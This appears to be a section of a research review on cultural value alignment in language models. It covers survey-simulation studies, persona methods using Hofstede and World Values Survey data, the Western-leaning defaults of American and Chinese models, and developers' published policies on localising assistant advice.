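Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, measured the loss across successive versions of one model. Each prompt described a real World Values Survey respondent in about 60 words, including age, country, religion, trust in others and position on the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. The model then predicted that person's answer to one of six questions. The test included 10,000 of these predictions, for respondents from 12 countries. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of the predicted answers divided by that of the real ones, so 1 is ideal. The five Western countries are Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands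 and the United States.

| Version | Exact answers | Spread, all | Spread, five Western countries | Spread, seven others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B before post-training | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After training on example replies | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After training on preferences | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
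| Preference-trained version, trained further on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Training on example replies removed half of the spread and opened a gap between Western and other countries that the original model didn't have. Training on survey answers improved accuracy but widened that gap. The resulting model kept 87% of the real spread for Britain, 16% for Ethiopia and 11% for Nigeria.

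The original model's answers were widely spread, but they were less accurate than always choosing the most common answer to each question, which would have been right 52.6% of the time. The spread is therefore not evidence that the model captured who disagrees with whom. Some loss of spread is unavoidable when a model gives its single best guess for each person. If 60% of people with a certain description answer "yes", the best guess for all of them is "yes". Ziaei estimates that the best possible guesses from these descriptions would keep about 31% of the spread on average. Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya fell below that level, so the model missed differences that the descriptions could have revealed.

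*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found no consistent relation between how varied a country's survey answers are and how accurately models simulate them. Variety within a population is therefore not enough to explain why models simulate it poorly.

The worst loss came on a question about whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. The survey-trained model predicted "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents, and GPT-4o also gave everyone the same answer. In Kenya, the real average was 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 10. Most people would want an assistant to reject domestic violence, but a researcher using this simulation to plan a campaign against it in Kenya would conclude that none was needed.

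Raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes the model's choices more random, only increased the spread from 0.50 to 0.51. Sending 5% of the questions to a smaller, less accurate model increased it from 0.51 to 0.62 on a held-out part of the data, and from 0.13 to 0.36 for Nigeria. This improvement is partly superficial, because another model's errors can widen a distribution without representing any actual Nigerians.

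A narrow default would matter less if users could still steer the model away from it, but Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, found that training can also make this harder. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each offering two actions that represent opposite ends of a Hofstede dimension. One power distance question, which closely resembles the Japanese user's, is whether to defend your view or defer to a team leader's experience when the two of you disagree.

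The researchers trained separate copies of a model towards each end of each dimension and tested them on questions left out of training. They then trained the Llama 3.1 copies on a different task, identifying the answer that fits a described point of view. A copy passed the second and third tests on a question only if it succeeded for both ends.

| Llama 3.1, average of 12 copies | Before | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
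|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows an instruction to take either side | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises which answer fits each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

One-sided training made the model nearly useless to anyone who wanted the other view, even if the prompt asked for it. The effect was smaller when the model answered in its own words. Its score fell from 6.28 to 5.12 when it was told to take the side opposed to its training, on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, so it could still lean toward the requested side. Recognition training restored the model's ability to switch sides and mostly preserved its default, but the tasks are so similar that the improvement may partly come from practice.

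Disagreement in the training data did little to stop the model from favoring the majority. In a version that used reinforcement learning, the researchers reversed a quarter of the preferences. At the strongest setting, the model chose the majority's side 93% of the time, about the same as with unanimous preferences (92%). With a 55–45 split, it still did so 70% of the time.

These models received far more one-sided training than an ordinary assistant would, so the figures don't describe any product. But they are a warning to developers who want to train a model towards Japan's Hofstede profile, because a model that has learned to favour deference could become worse at helping the Japanese user when she says she wants to object.

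### Personas with real survey answers

One remedy is to replace the description of an imagined average citizen with descriptions of many real respondents. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* draws individuals from a country's World Values Survey sample and turns their answers on subjects such as religion, authority and family into short descriptions. A model answers new questions as each person, and the researchers average across people the probabilities it gives each option.

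The study tested twelve models on ten countries, including Japan, Ghana, Jordan and Sweden. For most combinations of model and country, the value-based personas predicted average answers better than country names or demographic details did. The gains were largest for countries that models usually represent badly, such as Ghana. Adding nationality to the personas helped only a little, so the values had already supplied most of the information it would have added.

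The simulated answers were still too uniform. Raising the temperature T spreads them out, but it also tends to pull the average towards the middle of the scale. The researchers therefore add a correction:

new probability of option r ∝ (old probability)^(1/T) × exp(βr)

They choose β so that the average returns to its old value. An invented example shows the effect with T = 2:

| Probability of each answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
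|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 1% | 9% | 64% | 25% | 4.11 | 0.68 |
| Higher temperature only | 6% | 6% | 17% | 44% | 28% | 3.83 | 1.07 |
| With the correction | 2% | 3% | 13% | 45% | 37% | 4.11 | 0.91 |

The researchers set T using the spread of human answers to some questions. On the questions they left out, the corrected distributions came much closer to the human ones. The correction doesn't change the model's averages, so it can't make them less accurate or fix wrong ones.

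The method is demanding because it needs individual survey answers from each country, enough human results to set T, and access to the model's probabilities. A few personas recover much of the gain, but the method works only where someone has already surveyed the population. The new questions also came from the same survey as the personas, so the results may not carry over to advice or behaviour.

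### Personas that disagree

The method in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) needs less information about individuals. It represents a country by four personas, one each for younger, middle-aged and older people and one for the whole population, all based on World Values Survey summaries. The model evaluates a dilemma as each persona, and the method then moves the model's answer towards the personas' average.

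The reasoning is that a divided panel is a less reliable guide. If the correct move away from the model's default is Δ, and N personas scatter independently around the right answer with variance τ², the best fraction of the average move to apply is

Δ² / (Δ² + τ²/N)

With four personas and Δ = 1, the fraction is 80% when the variance is 1 and 50% when it is 4. In practice nobody knows Δ, so the method instead runs two random searches for an adjustment that no persona strongly opposes. The more the searches differ, the less of the adjustment it keeps. It then blends the result with a running average of its earlier decisions for the same country.

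The main test used dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, with human answers from 20 countries. The method brought six of seven models 10% to 24% closer to the human preferences and the smallest model 3% closer. It needs no training, but it needs survey data, which exist for about 66 countries and territories, and the model's score for each answer option.

The disagreement step contributed nothing to this gain, since removing it slightly improved the results for all seven models. Most of the benefit came from the average of the personas and the running average. Using the right country's profile also made little difference. Substituting the profile of the most distant country raised the error by about 0.02 on one model and by no more than 0.003 on another, compared with total improvements of roughly 0.07 and 0.09 respectively. For four of the seven models, making the answers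 less extreme worked better than the full method, although choosing how much required looking at the human answers.

The method also targets a country's average preference, not the variety of views within it. When Dao-Sy and colleagues asked for the full distribution of answers to opinion polls, averaging the four personas' probabilities came closer to the human results than their own method did.

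### From country names to Hofstede profiles

| Study | Cultural information given to the model | Use of Hofstede's work |
|---|---|---|
| Eriksson and colleagues | Country name | None |
| Chae and colleagues | Country name, with or without a persona | None |
| Wang | Country name and personal details | None |
| Asseri and Asseri | Nationality, age and gender | Questionnaire and comparison scores |
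| Ziaei | Country and values from the World Values Survey | None |
| Dierking and colleagues | Description of one end of a dimension | Definitions of the opposing views |
| *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* | Individual World Values Survey answers | None |
| Dao-Sy and colleagues | World Values Survey summaries | Comparison scores in one extra test |

*Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (2026) used Hofstede's scores to adjust the traits of simulated people from six nations. The differences between nations matched the published directions in up to 75% of cases, though the personas had been adjusted using the same scores. Gemma 3 4B separated the cultures strongly, while the larger Gemma 3 27B barely did, so the same profile could produce caricatures in one model and nearly erase the differences between countries in another.

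The finding about variety within a country probably carries over best to Hofstede profiles. A fixed profile, like a country's name, gives every simulated Japanese person the same text, and its six averages contain no information about how much people differ. A profile may also do little to correct a wrong average. When Dao-Sy and colleagues added a summary of each country's values to the prompt of one model, Phi-4, its distance from the human preferences fell only from 0.454 to 0.452. In their extra test on CDEval, naming the country matched the order of Hofstede's scores better than their personas did, with average correlations of 0.27 and 0.13.

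The Hofstede profile itself can cause errors in simulated differences between countries. A model that accurately followed Hofstede's original individualism scores for Japan and the United States would exaggerate the difference between them, and no correction to the model would fix that.

Sampling scores around the national average, as Ni and colleagues did, adds variety, but drawing the six scores separately loses the correlations between values found in real people. A persona based on one respondent's answers keeps that person's combination of values, even if the national profile makes it seem unlikely. For example, a Japanese employee might respect her manager's rank and still think she should tell him when he is wrong.

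## Whose values a deployed model reflects

When nobody tells a model which culture to follow, its answers to value surveys are usually closest to those of people in rich Western countries, even if a Chinese company made it. A Hofstede profile replaces these default values with others that someone has to choose. The options include the developer's own standards, a national average, the range of opinion in a country, and whatever the user says she wants.

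### Default values in five OpenAI models

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. The researchers told each model to answer as "an average human being", or something similar, and compared the answers with survey results from 107 countries and territories. OpenAI has since released much newer models, but later research often builds on this study.

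A model that followed this instruction accurately should be near the middle of the map. GPT-4o was instead 0.20 units from Finland, 4.10 from Jordan and 3.95 from Ghana. All five models leaned towards self-expression values, which include tolerance of foreigners and support for gender equality. They varied more on the other axis, where GPT-4o was fairly secular and GPT-4 was close to the global average.

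The researchers then told the models to answer as a person born and living in each country. This brought GPT-4o closer to the real position of 71% of the countries, but some results became much worse:

| | GPT-4o's distance, no country named | GPT-4o's distance, country named |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Average of all countries | 2.42 | 1.57 |

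On these ten questions, the model would have served a Finnish user better without a cultural instruction. A developer who adds one for every user should therefore check its effect country by country, because the average improved even though the results for some countries got worse. Tao and colleagues also warn that a model's survey answers may not predict what it does in ordinary conversation.

### Do Chinese models have Chinese values?

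OpenAI is an American company, so its models' default values might reflect where they were made. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten American and ten Chinese models, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. The test used 36 statements from a questionnaire on moral values and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether actions such as divorce or euthanasia are justifiable. Each model answered 20 times in each condition.

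They compared the models' average answers with those of individual people, about 500 per country for the moral questionnaire and more than 2,300 per country for the survey. They first removed any general tendency to give high or low ratings, which makes their similarity measure equivalent to a correlation.

Every model compared gave answers closer to those of Americans than to those of Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, the models' correlation with Americans was about 0.30 higher than with Chinese people. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models, and on the moral questionnaire a model's origin made no reliable difference. The survey comparison left out five models, including GPT-4o and Ernie 4.5, because they refused to answer some questions.

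The gap of 0.30 remained even though the researchers had matched the language to the people, so that the models answered in Chinese when compared with Chinese people. When they varied both the language and the persona, matching the language raised the correlation by an average of 0.042, and giving the model the matching nationality raised it by 0.038.

The moral questionnaire is weaker evidence than the survey. Even the Chinese participants' average answers correlated slightly better with individual Americans than with individual Chinese people, perhaps because the Chinese participants agreed less with one another. But this gap was larger for each of the 20 models, so disagreement among the participants cannot explain all of the models' gap.

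The American lean came from particular subjects. Like Americans, the models put great weight on avoiding harm to others. They also rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese people did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable. Leaving out questions about authority made the models look even more American. A model with broadly American values therefore won't necessarily encourage an employee to defy her boss.

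*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) concluded the opposite, that models reflect the values of the countries that developed them. It compared two American models with two Chinese ones on 281 statements from the debate website Kialo. For example, the American models tended to agree that unpaid internships should be banned and the Chinese ones to disagree, which the researchers interpreted as a difference in power distance.

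The main comparison used only statements on which the two groups had responded differently. This exaggerates the contrast, because disagreeing with a statement scores the opposite of agreeing with it. If the groups gave the same answer to 90 statements out of 100, their scores would still be far apart on the other ten. The scores for all relevant statements, from −2 to +2, are less tidy:

| Dimension | GPT-4.1, in English | Llama 3, in English | DeepSeek-R1, in Chinese | Qwen 2.5, in Chinese |
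|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.43 | −0.04 |
| Individualism | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Masculinity | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.55 | 0.00 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | −0.67 | 0.07 | −0.11 | −0.48 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Indulgence | −0.34 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.70 |

If we average the two models from each country, the differences between the countries go in the same direction as the published country scores on five of the six dimensions, and uncertainty avoidance is a tie. But on every dimension, two models from the same country differ more than the two countries' model averages do. DeepSeek-R1 scores lower on power distance than GPT-4.1 and higher on indulgence than either American model, the opposite of what China's scores would predict. With only two models per country, the pattern could easily be due to which ones the researchers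 chose.

The two studies are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Chinese models could differ slightly from American ones in the expected direction and still be closer to Americans than to Chinese people. Haslett and colleagues could detect this because they compared the models with people from both countries. The debate study mainly compared models with each other and with published scores, so Haslett and colleagues' conclusion is better supported, at least for moral questions.

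Other research doesn't settle how much a model's origin matters. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026) found that Western models put autonomy first and Chinese models favoured harmony. *AI models as cultural beings* (Tan, Han and colleagues, 2026) also found distinct cultural perspectives in ChatGPT and China's ErnieBot. But *Faithful or evasive?*, a study of translation, cites an evaluation in which models grouped more by how developers had trained them to behave than by nationality.

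### Where the default values come from

Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, is one likely source of the values a model reflects. Haslett and colleagues cite an estimate that about half the text on the web is in English. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* cites an analysis of more than 1,800 datasets, most of them from Europe and North America, in which African and South American creators accounted for less than 0.2% of the total. Chinese developers may also have trained on the output of American models, as OpenAI has alleged of DeepSeek. This would pass on American values without anyone having chosen them.

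Post-training is the other likely source. Developers commonly train models to be harmless, and the American participants in Haslett's study valued avoiding harm most. According to the debate study, post-training is the more likely cause because it is hard to deliberately bias a dataset as large as the web. Both explanations are largely guesswork, since developers reveal little about either stage.

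The best way to separate the two causes is to test the same model before and after post-training. Ziaei's test of Llama 3.1 is direct evidence that post-training affects the variety of answers, but it does not show whether post-training changes which side they favour.

Developers' intentions matter too, but they don't fully determine the result. The Chinese government has required the country's models to embody socialist values since 2023, yet Haslett and colleagues found that Chinese models resembled Americans. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, wants its models to have, and by its own account it plays a crucial role in training. Anthropic also uses it to produce training material for future versions of Claude, so its writers' values probably have some influence on every conversation.

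### One request, four targets

Suppose an accountant in India, where the power distance score is 77, writes to an assistant: "My manager has ordered me to give up my leave so that his nephew can take those days. How do I challenge this?" The advice depends on what the assistant is trying to match:

| Target | What determines the advice | Likely advice |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's values | The company's rules and training examples | Object politely, ask for a reason and keep a record |
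| The national average | India's survey averages or Hofstede scores | Accept the order, or ask a senior relative or colleague to intervene |
| The range of views in India | How opinions vary among Indian employees | Some would accept it, some would speak to him privately and some would complain formally; here is what each could cost you |
| Her own stated values | What she has written | Here is a message challenging the order; how much risk are you willing to take? |

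Advice based on the developer's values may be sensible, but it can also depend on conditions that she doesn't have, such as a personnel department that will protect her. The national average is a poor target here because she wants to know how to challenge the order, not whether most Indians would.

Models also have trouble representing the values of a given population. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* found that models overestimate the moral concerns of Western populations and underestimate those of others, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass and the results reveal a key blind spot*. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that models told to answer as Indians gave answers closer to those of Americans.

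Describing the range of views would show her that other Indian employees do object, which a single average would not show. But simulated populations are usually too uniform, and their accuracy varies by group. *Implicit bias in digital health* found that models reproduced the health attitudes of internet users, and of richer and better-educated people, more accurately than those of others. If the same is true of work, an assistant might describe the options of a software engineer in Bangalore more accurately than those of a factory worker in Bihar.

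Her stated values are the best guide to what the advice should achieve, but the assistant can't predict from them how her manager will react. For that, it needs facts about her firm, her contract, the law and perhaps local custom. The assistant can therefore use a country's culture to help choose a method, but not to decide her goal.

### Describing, softening and endorsing

An assistant can use knowledge of a local norm in three ways, and the accountant might welcome only the first two:

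- **Describing it:** "In many Indian firms, staff rarely contradict a manager in front of others."
- **Adapting the tone:** "Sir, may I speak to you privately about my leave? I had made plans for those days and would like to keep them."
- **Endorsing it:** "He is your senior, so you should accept his decision."

Models seem to describe norms better than they act them out. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models. Asking GPT-5.4 how someone from a country would answer moved its answers closer to the real survey answers by an average of 0.073 on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling it to answer as if it came from that country moved them 0.031 closer, and only stating "I am from" the country moved them 0.007 closer.

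Asking for a prediction was also the best method for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3, though it made no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Prediction worked well on religion but badly on trust in institutions, which matters to anyone deciding whether to make a formal complaint. For the accountant, a developer could have the model predict how an Indian manager would probably react and use that in its advice, without making the assistant play an Indian.

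Changing a message's tone can also change its substance. If the polite message above ended with "but I will of course do as you think best", the accountant would no longer be challenging the order. An instruction like the one Dai and colleagues use for high power distance allows either version.

The language of a prompt can also change what a model recommends. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* described a friend's symptoms of depression to models in English and in Chinese. In English, the models judged the depression more severe and were more likely to suggest a therapist. Earlier research had found a similar difference in people, so this might count as good cultural alignment. But the friend's symptoms, and presumably the need for treatment, were the same in both languages.

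Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten dilemmas, including one much like the accountant's request. In that one, an employee is certain that a manager's decision will do harm, but works in a place where objecting to a senior seems disrespectful and can damage a career. All three models tended to advise caution and deference. Because the prompt described the risk, this may have been a sensible response to the employee's situation rather than a cultural assumption.

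Two other models scored all the replies from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). The next table shows the effect of adding a sentence such as "I am from Japan" to a prompt already in the local language, averaged over the ten dilemmas and three models:

| Language and country | No country stated | Country stated |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish, Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 |
| Chinese, China | 3.95 | 3.50 |
| Japanese, Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 |
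| Hindi, India | 3.15 | 2.93 |
| German, Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 4.10 | 4.27 |

One sentence about where the user comes from changed the advice, usually in favour of the group. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the scoring models were given the user's country and stereotypes about it may have affected their scores.

Jeripity Venkata's main result, that the advice is more individualist than local values, is much less reliable. The paper measures local attitudes to authority and gender roles with World Values Survey questions 71 and 75, but *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* lists both as questions about trust in institutions. Jeripity Venkata's claim that models treat Japanese users as more collectivist than they are rests partly on the same mistake.

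### The case for each approach

The best argument for adapting to local norms is that the user has to live with the consequences. If the accountant in Chennai copies a blunt email that would be normal in Seattle, she may lose her job. An assistant that refuses to adapt isn't neutral, since it still has the default values that Tao and colleagues measured. They also point out that messages written with a model may misrepresent their senders and could make them seem out of place in their own organisations.

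With the same standards everywhere, fair treatment doesn't depend on a user's nationality. Developers can also test one set of standards more thoroughly than a hundred, and they can cite it when a government asks for lower standards. Amanda Askell, a lead author of Claude's constitution, argues that there is "a kind of shared ethics across people and cultures". Her examples, reported in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), are that people like to be respected and dislike being manipulated.

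This is plausible for broad principles, but people who agree on respect can disagree about what it requires. The accountant's manager may think respect means obedience, while the accountant thinks it means keeping a promise about leave. Haslett and colleagues make a similar point about harmlessness. A model that rejects corporal punishment reflects one side of a disagreement, because some parents consider such punishment good for their children.

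Presenting several views keeps one company from deciding moral questions for hundreds of millions of people. It works best when the user is undecided. If the accountant had asked whether to object, hearing how different colleagues would see it could have helped her decide. Once she has decided, a survey of opinion is less useful to her than the message she asked for. An assistant that covers views in proportion to their popularity may also say little about those held by a small minority.

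Letting users choose makes sense because they know most about their own lives, and the assistant often needs to ask them only one question. But many people never change a setting, so the developer's default still affects most conversations. Users' choices also affect other people. The manager could ask the assistant to word his order so that nobody dares to object, but his right to choose his own values doesn't oblige the assistant to help him intimidate his staff.

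These approaches conflict less if each governs a different part of the answer. Common standards can set limits on what the assistant will do for anyone, the user can set the goal, and local knowledge can guide the wording and the estimate of risk. The hard cases are those in which the user accepts a local norm that conflicts with the common standards.

### When the majority norm works against the user

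A power distance score can rise because junior staff are afraid to contradict their boss, so a high score doesn't show that they approve of hierarchy. An assistant that recommends silence because of the score could reinforce that fear.

Averages can also hide who benefits from a norm. If 70% of a country's men and 40% of its women agree that men should come first when jobs are scarce, and there are equal numbers of men and women, 55% of the population agrees. An assistant matching the majority would adopt the norm even though most women do not agree with it. Small minorities have even less influence on the average.

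In another of Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas, a woman who married six months ago writes that her husband and both families expect her to leave her job, but she doesn't want to give up her career. An assistant that matched the average view in a conservative country might tell her to quit, despite her clearly stated preference. It could serve her better by helping her keep the job while taking the pressure seriously, for example by asking whether she depends on her husband's family for housing or could be in danger.

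Some women in that situation would choose to leave work, and an assistant with firm Western defaults might treat their decision as a mistake. The same rule protects them, because the user's own view should count for more than either the national average or the developer's opinion. This rule is harder to apply when a user may be repeating what her family told her to want. The assistant can then ask what she would prefer if nobody objected, but it shouldn't assume from her nationality that she is under pressure.

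### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Several of its rules bear on cultural profiles:

- On moral questions, the assistant should by default give relevant context, including different cultural perspectives, without taking a side. The exceptions are fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery, which it should clearly call wrong.
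- It should describe less familiar institutions with respect. In OpenAI's example, a good answer about the jirga, a council of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan, explains why communities value it and also mentions criticism on human rights grounds. A bad answer recommends replacing it with modern courts.
- When helping people make decisions, it should apply the same standards to everyone and not favour anyone because of demographic details, unless the law or the context requires it.

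The third rule could prevent an assistant from giving a woman weaker advice than a man about the same order. It may not rule out a national profile, because a developer could argue that the user's country is relevant context.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) explains how the company applies such rules to local versions of ChatGPT. Localisation may change the language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts. If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. It must also identify anything added. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no change to the rules on culture in the updates of December 2025 and August 2026.

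The limit on localisation is clearer for facts than for advice. OpenAI could check a factual claim such as "Indian employees rarely object openly", but a cultural profile could change a judgement such as "you should wait" without altering any fact.

In an article on its approach to the *Model Spec*, OpenAI says it doesn't want to train models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, because that would make the company a judge of morality "at a very broad level". OpenAI still has to make moral judgements when it chooses the defaults and exceptions, but it leaves more of the remaining choices to developers and users.

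Anthropic relies more on the model's own judgement. In a passage of its constitution quoted in the blog post *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the company says it wants people from many ethical traditions to recognise Claude as sensible, open-minded and "culturally savvy". This is hard to achieve, because an answer that seems sensible to the accountant may seem insolent to her manager. In *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, Anthropic also describes consulting scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Consultation brings in more views, but Anthropic still decides whom to invite and what to do with their advice.

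### Who picks the profile, and who is told?

OpenAI's strictest promises cover its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. In these products, personalisation and localisation may not override any rule above the lowest level, except to comply with the law. OpenAI encourages other companies that build on its models to do the same but doesn't require it. Such a company could put India's Hofstede scores in a workplace assistant's system prompt and tell the model to keep the prompt secret. Under OpenAI's rules, the assistant may refuse to reveal its instructions but shouldn't lie about them.

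A developer's instructions also outrank the user's. If the system prompt contained only the scores, the accountant's request for a firm message would still apply, because scores aren't instructions. If it contained "always advise employees to defer to their managers", the model would normally have to follow that instead, unless a higher rule forbade it. An employer that buys an assistant for its staff has an obvious reason to want such an instruction.

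Governments may also want to influence a model's values. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market*, which relays reporting by the news site Semafor, describes a planned version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI would train it further to use the local dialect and follow content restrictions that fit Emirati law and values. One person involved reportedly wanted it to "project a political line consistent with the monarchy's", which would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise not to change the balance of facts. OpenAI reportedly also planned to keep the standard version available there and to notify users when the law blocked a request.

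There is little evidence that Hofstede's scores are in commercial use. The Culture Factor tested several models in 2024 with 42 questions of its own based on the six dimensions. It gave the models national personas, with and without an explanation of Hofstede's theory, and found large inconsistencies between the expected and actual profiles, as the debate study reports. This audit of existing models doesn't show that any company has put the scores into an assistant. OpenAI describes its pilot for students in Estonia in terms of local curricula and teaching methods, which are far more specific than six national scores.

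If a developer used a profile, the user in Japan wouldn't know unless the developer told her. The developer could show her the assumption, such as "I am assuming that open disagreement is unusual where you work", and let her correct or delete it.
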